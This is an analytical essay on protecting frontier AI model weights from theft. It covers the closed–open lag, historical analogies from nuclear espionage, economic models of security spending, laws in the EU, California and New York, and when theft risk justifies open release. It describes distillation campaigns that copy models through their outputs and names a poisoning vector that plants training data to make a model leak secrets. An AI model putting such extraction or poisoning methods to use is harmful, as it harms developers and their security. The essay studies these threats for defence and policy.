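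Compression complicates this because the thief has to choose between an exact copy later and a damaged one sooner. With a four-month lag, the 100-day transfer leaves a lead of less than a month, while the 10-day compressed transfer leaves more than three and a half. Epoch's eight-point gap over four months is about two points a month. By that measure, the three months saved are worth about six points, so the thief should compress the file unless compression would lower the model's score by more than that. Time spent repairing the copy and setting up machines to run it also shortens the lead.

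Both sides of the dispute can cite a short lag. Supporters of the cost-raising argument can say that a developer doesn't need to protect a model for years, because even a few months of protection can make theft hardly worthwhile. Supporters of the impossibility argument can reply that a theft or an open release only gives people a few months early what everyone would soon have anyway, so a developer that spends heavily on security gains very little time.

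The value of a few months' delay depends on what people do with the time. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If so, a two-month delay is valuable. If a model helps attackers break into computer systems, defenders could use the delay to find and fix flaws, but if they do nothing, it only postpones the harm.

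A short lag between closed and open models reduces the benefit of keeping weights closed, but it also weakens the complaint that closed models harm universities and start-ups. If an equally capable open model arrives in four months, those groups don't have to wait long. The lag stays short only as long as somebody keeps publishing strong models. If the leading open developers stopped, a criminal group with no prospect of training its own model would have much more to gain from theft.

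### If the stolen model speeds up research

The formula assumes that a thief's advantage ends when an equal model becomes available. The advantage may last longer if the stolen model helps build better ones.

Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's AI research, and the lag is four months. A theft in month 1 gives the thief three months at double speed, which produces six months of ordinary progress. When an equal model arrives in month 4, the thief is three months ahead of where it would have been. A theft in month 3 would leave it only one month ahead. The two-month delay removes two-thirds of the gain, but the remaining one-month lead lasts beyond month 4.

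If the thief can use the extra progress to build a model that speeds up research further, the earliest months are worth the most. Each month of delay then does more good than the simple formula gives, but a single early theft also does more lasting harm. This supports part of the threshold view, because a single failure in the first weeks might come when security matters most.

The lag would also grow if only the developer had such a model. A developer working at double speed would gain a month of ordinary progress on its rival every month, so a four-month lag would grow to ten months after half a year. Stealing the model could then save the rival far more time than the lags measured in 2026. But if the rival were short of chips, the stolen model could speed up its work much less.

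### How much time the atomic spies saved

Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, by some estimates, the spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website and a weaker source, gives one to two years.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. He explains in *Why spy?* (2015) that the Soviets repeated all of the work themselves. They had to because they could not be sure that the spy Klaus Fuchs had described the bomb reliably, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. They also used public information, including the Smyth Report, the official American account of the U.S. bomb project.

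Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. If the spies saved one or two years, they shortened the work by a fifth to a third, since it would otherwise have taken five or six years. Holloway thought Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the stolen information, though more slowly (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

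Materials and industry were a bigger obstacle. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that a trust run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, reportedly thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That one find may have saved as much time as all the spies did, by the lower estimate. In AI, advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium.

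Groves would have recognised the cost-raising argument. According to Wellerstein, the better-informed generals wanted secrecy to gain time and make the bomb more expensive for other countries to build, but did not think it could deny them the bomb forever. Groves's security forces tapped telephones and opened letters, yet they caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

The extra time might not have been worth much to the West. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Western governments did not use their monopoly to launch a war or expand aggressively. An AI developer's government could also waste a lead if it didn't use the time to strengthen its own systems.

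Governments are also poor judges of how long a lead will last. In September 1948, the CIA thought the Soviets could test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and would probably do so in mid-1953. They tested one in August 1949. Researchers can measure the lag of open AI models directly, but a rival's secret models are as hard to assess as the Soviet bomb was.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a thief can run stolen weights almost at once and test the model's abilities in hours, though finding hidden sabotage could take longer. By contrast, when Soviet intelligence received a British report on the atomic bomb in October 1941, Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap.

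Second, a bomb design stolen in 1945 was still useful in 1949, but a frontier model would be badly out of date after four years. A thief who steals weights promptly could therefore eliminate most of the lag, a larger share than the atomic spies eliminated, but would probably save months instead of years.

### Centrifuges and determined states

The history of the gas centrifuge supports the impossibility argument better. Gas centrifuges separate the uranium that can fuel a bomb from the rest, and governments have long tried to restrict the equipment and materials needed to build them. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials.

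R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and his colleagues studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. Existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied. He thinks governments should concentrate on why states want the bomb.

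Kemp's evidence also shows that a barrier can be useful for a time. He accepts that technical obstacles can add to the problems of a badly organised state, and cites Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions held them back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, dates from 1970, before the barrier had gone. Kemp does not claim that the controls gave countries time to agree the treaty, but the dates are consistent with that. His study covers only states that started a programme, so it can't show how many never tried because the work looked too difficult.

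Most of the states that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this to their ties with other countries and the stigma of nuclear weapons. After stealing model weights, a state faces no comparable last step at which it might stop.

Kemp's subject is also closer to chip controls than to protecting weights, because the states he studied built their own centrifuges and did not have to steal them. The standard a centrifuge has to meet is also fixed. One good enough to make bomb fuel in the 1960s is still good enough today, so more countries can build one as ordinary manufacturing improves. A country trying to match the best AI models has to meet a standard that keeps rising. The centrifuge is therefore a better guide to a model that is dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as one that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon, than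 to a race between leading developers.

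## How much security is worth buying when attackers can choose their target

A developer that makes its weights harder to steal may stop a thief altogether, or may only send the thief to a competitor with a similar model. Switching to an easier target or another route is called displacement. The developer is safer whether the thief gives up or goes to a competitor, but everyone else gains much less if the theft still happens somewhere.

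### Varian's three cases

The security of a system often depends on several people who each bear the burden of their own effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways these efforts can combine, using the defence of a walled city as an illustration. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, attackers come over the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

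Each person in the model chooses an amount of effort, x, and receives

P(F) × v − c × x

Here v is what a working system is worth to that person, c is the cost of each unit of effort, and P(F) is the chance that the system holds. Depending on the case, F is the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest individual effort, or the largest.

People stop adding effort when its cost to them would exceed its value, so those with a high ratio of value (v) to cost (c) are willing to do the most. In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the most willing person does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing person, who therefore sets the level for everyone.

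Suppose three developers, each acting alone, would buy enough security to stop 90%, 70% and 50% of attacks. Together, they would stop 90% in the total-effort or best-shot case and 50% in the weakest-link case. Adding a fourth developer could raise the 90% figure or lower the 50% figure, but not the reverse.

Varian wrote about one shared system, whereas AI developers guard separate models. His results apply only to the extent that a theft from one developer harms the others. It harms them somewhat, because a thief who steals a competitor's equally good model becomes as strong a rival as one who steals their own. But only the victim faces angry customers and lawsuits, so each developer has an incentive, absent from Varian's model, to be harder to rob than the others.

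### Developers with near-equal models

A thief who needs only one frontier model can choose the least protected. The table shows how much this matters for three imaginary developers. Each has a 30% chance of losing its weights if attacked, and better security would cut that to 10%. The figures are the thief's chance of getting at least one model they want.

| What the thief does | No developer improves | One improves | Two improve | All three improve |
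|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only the softest target | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacks all three | 66% | 56% | 43% | 27% |
| Wants only the model of the first developer to improve | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row is a pure weakest-link case. The first two developers to improve their security protect themselves but don't reduce overall theft. A mid-tier state with one good team might behave like this if it could tell which developer was easiest to steal from. If an open-weight model were good enough for its purposes, the state could download that instead.

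A top state that can run many operations at once doesn't have to choose between targets, so the second row fits it better. Each developer that improves its security then reduces the danger to everyone, but by about 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 20.

In the third row, no attacks shift to another target. This is realistic when one model is clearly ahead, or is the only one that can do something the thief badly wants, such as automate AI research. It is also realistic when the thief has already spent years getting an agent into one company.

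Some protection works more like the best-shot case. If one developer pays a chipmaker to design a more secure AI chip, the others can buy it too, so each would prefer someone else to pay for the design. A government programme such as the SL5 sprint avoids that problem.

### What happened when Anthropic blocked copying

No public record shows a thief switching from one developer's weights to another's. The closest evidence concerns distillation, which copies a model by training another model on its answers.

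On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data taken from its Claude models by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is the most valuable material for training a copy. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, screens requests with a two-stage filter, and responds to persistent abuse with bans, usage caps or charges for blocked requests.

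The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises.

Later in October, the American technology outlet The Information reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* says the report's sources were unnamed people with direct knowledge. It also mentions Anthropic's new defences but doesn't say that they caused the copying of Astra.

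IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The article calls the allegations unverified because nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would support them.

The dates make the story less convincing. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI linked one campaign to people at Moonshot and traced its start to 1 July. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI said it had shut the whole network down by 28 July. Anthropic announced its results more than two months later, although it had been strengthening its defences for some time before the announcement.

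Chinese developers had also been copying several American companies' models at once for years. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning by three US security agencies, names six Chinese companies that had been taking data from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. Some of its dates are unreliable, because it lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. But if its main claim is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have tried to copy OpenAI's models even if Anthropic had done nothing to drive them away.

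They may simply have wanted the newest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was copying an older Claude model when Anthropic released a new one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Astra was new that autumn, so it would have attracted copiers even if Anthropic had done nothing.

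The evidence is better for small-scale displacement, where attackers blocked on one route switch to another. Anthropic said that whenever it banned an account, a new one took its place, and that one reseller had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks the first.

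Anthropic's work could still reduce the total amount of data copied even if copiers shifted heavily to OpenAI. Suppose copiers took 100 units of data from each company. If Anthropic then cut the amount taken from it by 95%, and the copiers made up 80% of that loss by taking more from OpenAI, the total would fall from 200 units to 181. Measuring the real effect would require comparable counts from both companies before and after the change.

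Thieves who want a model's weights would find it harder to switch targets than people who copy a model through its outputs. A copier needs only another account, whereas a spy service can reuse some of its software but can't move its agent from one company to another. Weight thieves are therefore most likely to switch while planning, before they have invested in one target.

### Stealing the ideas instead

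A thief who can't get the weights may go after the research behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against what they call algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They took 38 from RAND's earlier report on weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to talk, exploiting former employees, and planting training data that later makes a model leak information.

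These attacks work because an important idea can be conveyed in a few words. Participants in the RAND workshop pointed out that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are also in documents, messages and people's heads. The researchers say that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. A state would then have an obvious reason to try to steal the insights first.

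A criminal group that can't train a model has little use for a better training method, so the second route hardly matters to it. But a state with chips, data and engineers can use the method in every model it builds afterwards, so the method may be worth more to that state than any single set of weights.

Even then, stolen insights would help a country with fewer chips narrow the gap with its rival, but probably not close it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power, which is roughly China's position, would need methods about 32 months ahead of its rival's to train an equal model.

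### The Gordon–Loeb ceiling

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland derived a well-known rule for how much a company should spend on security. They showed that, for two broad families of security measures, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect.

In their model, a company would lose an amount L in a breach, which has probability v if the company spends nothing. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z). The company chooses z to maximise

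(v − S(z)) × L − z

The ceiling is easiest to derive when each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−kz). The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, vL, this is ln(m)/m, where m = kvL measures how effective security is for this company. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when m = e. It is smaller when m is higher, because the company needs less security, and when m is lower, because more spending isn't worth the money. When m is below 1, the company should spend nothing.

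The rule assumes that the company cares only about average gains and losses, makes one decision for one period, and counts only its own losses. It also assumes that security has diminishing returns and that attackers don't react to it. The last assumption fails when a thief can go elsewhere. If better security also persuades thieves to choose another company, each dollar spent on it protects the buyer more than it would against attackers who never change their plans.

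Varian's model does let the attacker react. Both sides choose how much to spend on effort, and the chance of a breach depends on the difference between their efforts. If protection costs the defender less than attacking costs the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attacker still keeps attacking. A developer might have the advantage against a criminal group but not against a top state.

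The 37% ceiling also fails for some kinds of security. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a company could be justified in spending up to 50% of its expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, and nearly 100% under slightly looser ones. For example, if each dollar of security lowers the risk by the same amount, and eliminating the risk costs 90% of the expected loss, then each dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, so the company should pay for all of it.

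The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds as long as no extra dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. That condition is false on the threshold view, because the last dollars before SL5 reduce risk far more than the first ones do. Someone who expected to lose $15 billion a year, and could prevent 85% of that loss only by reaching SL5, would be right to pay up to $12.75 billion.

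### What a company saves and what society saves

A company that follows the rule may still buy too little security, because the rule leaves out other people's losses. Suppose better security would cut the yearly risk of theft from 30% to 10% and cost $1.5 billion a year. The figures in the table are invented, and society's losses include the company's.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if someone steals the weights | $5 billion | $50 billion |
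| Expected yearly loss before | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected yearly loss after | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Saving | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Saving minus cost | −$0.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Gordon–Loeb ceiling | $0.55 billion | $5.5 billion |

The company would lose $0.5 billion a year by buying security worth $10 billion to society, so it has a sound commercial reason to refuse. A government could make the purchase profitable with a subsidy of slightly more than $0.5 billion a year, or require it by law.

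Displacement reduces only the second column. If half of the prevented thefts happened at other developers instead, and did as much harm there, society would save $5 billion instead of $10 billion. The spending would remain worthwhile for society unless more than 85% of the thefts moved. The evidence on distillation is too limited to rule out displacement that high for copying, but weight thieves face much higher costs when they switch targets.

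The company would still save about $1 billion no matter how many thefts moved to other targets. If enough thefts moved, private incentives to buy security could therefore be too strong instead of too weak, and developers could spend heavily just to divert the same thief to one another. In this example, that would happen only if nearly all the thefts moved and the company gained more from the security than it paid for it.

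### What stronger security costs a developer

Security also restricts daily work in ways that a security budget doesn't show. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect few constraints at the first two of their security levels for protecting insights, and noticeable ones at level 3. At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. They must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and have their publications reviewed. The developer bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers and replaces its hardware on a short schedule.

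At level 5, all work on the most sensitive insights takes place at approved sites, possibly with living quarters, and nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. This rule is designed to prevent researchers from combining ideas from different projects, which is often how they make progress. The developer also buys equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, and makes no exceptions even when its systems are down.

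Weights are a single digital object, so a developer can protect them with fewer restrictions on how people talk and travel. But isolated machines and shielded buildings make data centres more expensive, and staff who need several approvals to use a model will run fewer experiments.

Slower research hurts a developer mostly by weakening its position against competitors. If security slowed its work by 10%, it would make 10.8 months of progress in a year and lose 1.2 months to an honest rival without the same precautions. The precautions might also delay a thief by two months, increasing the developer's lead over the thief, but a chief executive may notice the loss to the rival much sooner.

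Experts disagree about whether these costs are justified. The RAND researchers found that people from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential for defending against states. People on both sides of the cost question generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company had anything valuable enough to justify the expense.

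Anthropic's defences against copying did not change how its researchers worked, but the Tribune reports that they meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The company's filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, or fewer than 1,000 in every million legitimate requests if the rate is per request.

### Company promises and legal duties

Developers have to decide what to spend on security before they know how dangerous a model is. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. It did so because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor in important tests and the company could no longer rule out the need.

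Other promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, recommends SL4 but does not commit to following that recommendation alone. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also recommended security levels for the whole industry. The company said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same, because some measures achieve much less when only one developer takes them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

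These conditions make sense in a weakest-link case, where a lone developer could pay for SL4 only for the thief to steal from another developer instead. They make less sense when the thief wants one particular model, or when several criminal groups each attack whichever company they can reach. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to wait should therefore say which of these cases it expects.

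The law requires less than SL4. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply. Those who sign it must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers they expect. This leaves developers considerable room to decide whether to expect attacks from a top state.

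The code also exempts a model from these security commitments if an openly downloadable model is more capable. This follows from the reasoning about soft targets, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the duty in the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The Act sets no minimum level of security, and developers must report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A spy service could therefore steal a model and use it quietly without triggering that duty. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report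 an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example, better security would cost the company $0.5 billion a year more than it would save, so a $1 million fine would not change the company's decision. Bad publicity after a broken promise might matter more.

Varian suggested a stronger remedy for weakest-link cases, in which a court sets a level of due care. Anyone who met it would owe nothing, and anyone who fell short would pay for the others' losses. Making one party compensate the others after every failure wouldn't work, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to make an effort, and the weakest-link case needs effort from everyone. If the company in the example had to pay society's full $50 billion loss whenever it fell below the standard, it would spend $1.5 billion to avoid that.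 But it would probably go bankrupt before paying that much, so a regulator might have to check its security before a theft instead of leaving the matter to a court afterwards.

Varian also gives developers a reason not to wait for each other. In a weakest-link case, parties that choose their security levels at the same time can all get stuck at a low level, or even at zero, because none gains by being the only one to do more. If one party moves first and the others can see its level, they all settle at the highest level that the least willing party will accept. Developers keep their security levels private, so a first mover would need outside inspectors to confirm its level before its rivals could know what to match.

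## When the risk of theft justifies release, and when it does not

Supporters of the impossibility argument reason that because a state can steal the weights, publishing them adds no harm. We can test when this holds by comparing the expected harm of publishing the weights with that of withholding them.

### Expected harm with and without release

The comparison needs four quantities:

- P is the chance that a top state steals the weights.
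- r is the chance that the stolen copy then spreads to everyone.
- S is the harm if the state has a copy but the public does not.
- A is the harm if everyone has one.

If the developer keeps the weights closed, the expected harm is

P × ((1 − r) × S + r × A)

If it publishes them, the harm is A, since the state gets its copy along with everyone else. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the extra harm from release, which has two parts:

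(1 − P) × A + P × (1 − r) × (A − S)

The first part is the harm that closure prevents when the state never gets the weights. The second is the harm it prevents when the state gets them but nobody else does. As long as S is no greater than A, both parts are zero only if theft is certain (P = 1) and the stolen copy either reaches everyone (r = 1) or does as much harm in one state's hands as it would in everyone's (S = A).

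The table applies the formula to two imaginary models with invented figures. Small groups could do serious damage with the broad-risk model. Nearly all the danger from the single-rival model comes from what one government would do with it.

| | Broad-risk model | Single-rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if everyone has it (A) | 100 | 100 |
| Harm if only the state has it (S) | 40 | 95 |
| Chance of theft (P) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
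| Chance that the copy spreads (r) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm if closed | 41.6 | 91.2 |
| Extra harm from release | 58.4 | 8.8 |

Theft is likely in both cases, but release more than doubles the expected harm from the broad-risk model and adds less than a tenth to the harm from the other. The chance of theft explains only a little of this difference. If theft of the broad-risk model were certain, release would still add 48 units of harm. If its S rose to 95 and the chance of theft stayed at 80%, release would add only 23.2. For a model like this, the harm that people other than the thief would do with their copies matters more than how easy theft is, which is what Andreessen, Musk and Horowitz talked about.

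The formula makes closure look somewhat safer than it is because it leaves out other thieves and people who misuse a closed model through the developer's own service. If there were also a 10% chance that criminals stole the broad-risk model and posted it online, the expected harm under closure would rise from 41.6 to about 47.4.

S could also be greater than A if, as Zuckerberg thought in his August 2026 essay, a superhuman AI hacker would be more dangerous in one person's hands than in everyone's. If S were 120 in the single-rival model, keeping the model closed would lead to an expected harm of 110.2, and release would be safer even if it had no other benefits. But when a state steals a closed model, the developer still has the original and can let its customers and government use it for defence. S would therefore exceed A only if defenders could do much more with their own copies than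 with a hosted model.

### Theft in month six is not release on day one

The formula treats a theft as if it happened on the day the developer would have published. Suppose the state steals the model after six months, an equally good open model arrives after twelve, and harm builds up evenly until then. Theft then causes half as much harm. Closure leads to 20.8 units of harm for the broad-risk model and 45.6 for the single-rival model. For the latter, release therefore adds 54.4 units instead of 8.8. Near-certain theft is a good argument for release only if the theft comes early.

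A shorter lag, such as the four months that Epoch AI measured in May 2026, would reduce the harm from both theft and release. But harm does not always build up evenly over time. A state that wants the weights for one attack in month eight is no worse off if it gets them in month six rather than earlier.

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later, but it can't take back a release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing the risks of open models. A developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its model is therefore has a reason to wait. Suppose release would bring 35 units of benefit and add either 2 or 60 units of harm, with equal probability. Publishing at once gives an average net gain of 4. Suppose instead that the developer waits for tests that show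 how much harm release would add, and that the delay reduces the benefit by 5 units. It can then publish only if the added harm is 2, which gives a net gain of 28 half the time and zero otherwise, or 14 on average.

Postponing release helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. A company that doesn't test the model during the delay loses the benefits of releasing it earlier and learns nothing new about it.

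### Marginal risk

This way of comparing the two choices comes from the 2024 debate over open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as web search. An open model that gives the same information about a virus as Wikipedia, for example, adds little risk.

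They proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

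They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

In their two trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. But they judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, had already harmed people, and could run on a phone.

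The result for software flaws depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for such attacks. Since then, open models have moved closer to closed ones in hacking ability, and attackers have used ARTEX in real intrusions. The method still applies, but someone would have to redo the assessment.

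A few months after that paper, NTIA (2024) used the same approach in a report on open models and recommended that the government monitor them without yet restricting them. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three tests:

- It is greater for a powerful model with open weights than for the same kind of model with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including less capable AI models.
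- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already widely available.

The last test matters for the argument about theft because a secret copy held by a spy service does not make the weights widely available, so it does not reduce the marginal risk of publishing them. NTIA also warned against reasoning that resembles the impossibility argument. Assessing marginal risk is meant to stop governments from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, but it "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist.

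The result can change completely depending on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow release to be compared with the world as it is or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the model only through a hosted service. People who make the impossibility argument compare release with a world in which the state already has the weights, while people who ignore theft assume a world in which nobody outside the company ever gets them. The closed side of the formula is an average of these worlds, weighted by how likely each is.

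### What researchers have added since 2024

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if the marginal risk of each one looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the existing risk by 5%, the total risk would rise by about 63%.

OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how this could happen. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of the models, gave more weight than the company's earlier assessments did to the harm a release would add beyond what existing technology already allows, because a developer can do little after publishing weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical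 biological know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

On that test, gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the best open models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert, so open models as a group could by then do far more than repeat Wikipedia. Each developer could truthfully have said that its own release made little difference. A developer can account for this cumulative progress by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest open model.

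Testers will overestimate how much a new model's release adds if they retrain only that model for harmful uses, because a criminal could retrain the older open models too. OpenAI's researchers tested the competing open models without first retraining them in this way.

Tse and colleagues extend the approach to the whole process of managing an open model's risks. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. They recommend acting at lower levels of dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, because after an open release the developer can't monitor use or withdraw access. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because it would restrict Z.AI itself. They leave out the risk of losing control of AI because they find no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

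The main difficulty is still measuring how much risk a release adds. NTIA called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" in a passage quoted by Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Most research on what models can do used models that were already public, so researchers might find evidence of a danger only after the release that caused it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still found it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

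Developers can sometimes decide without a precise estimate of the chance of theft. If releasing the broad-risk model would bring benefits worth 30 units, closure is better whatever that chance is, because release adds at least 48 units of harm even if theft is certain. For the single-rival model, with benefits worth 15 units, closure is better only if the chance of theft is below about 89%, so its developer needs a good estimate.

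### Comparing a real option with an ideal one

The economist Harold Demsetz described a mistake that both sides of this dispute can make. In a 1969 article, he accused fellow economist Kenneth Arrow of taking a "nirvana approach", which means looking for gaps between the ideal and the real, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. People who reason this way compare an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal one, according to a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). Demsetz thought they should compare "alternative real institutional arrangements".

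Even if a state can steal the weights, closure should be compared with release, which is the actual alternative. For the broad-risk model, the expected harm is 41.6 under closure and 100 under release. Someone who says closure has failed because the weights can be stolen is comparing it with perfect closure, under which the expected harm would be zero. That is a fair criticism of the security, but anyone who concludes from it that publishing must be better commits what Demsetz called the "grass is always greener" fallacy.

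Supporters of closure make the same mistake when they compare real release with closure that never leaks. For the single-rival model, they would credit closure with preventing 100 units of harm when it would prevent only 8.8. They may also commit what Demsetz called "the fallacy of the free lunch" by assuming that developers can have SL5 security without slowing research or paying for guarded buildings.

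His criticism does not apply to someone who compares the two real options and finds little difference between them. A person who accepts the figures for the single-rival model can support release without any illusion about perfect security.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The impossibility argument also resembles a familiar moral excuse, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in a 1975 paper (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise take the job.

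Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he cannot simply dismiss the excuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that in his view an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thinks people often overlook the difference they make.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway requires them to do the same thing with the same result. A state that steals a model without publishing it causes harm S, not the harm A that publication would cause. The excuse fits better when a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model. If the competitor will publish next week, a developer that publishes today directly adds only a week of harm.

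Even then, its decision may influence other people. Glover argues that a scientist who refuses on principle can slightly change how colleagues see the work. He adds that most people's refusals attract little notice, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is also well known, so its decision is more likely to influence others than an unknown chemist's would be.

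Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's action makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. If four developers each publish because they expect the other three to, all four models become public even if every developer would have preferred that none did.

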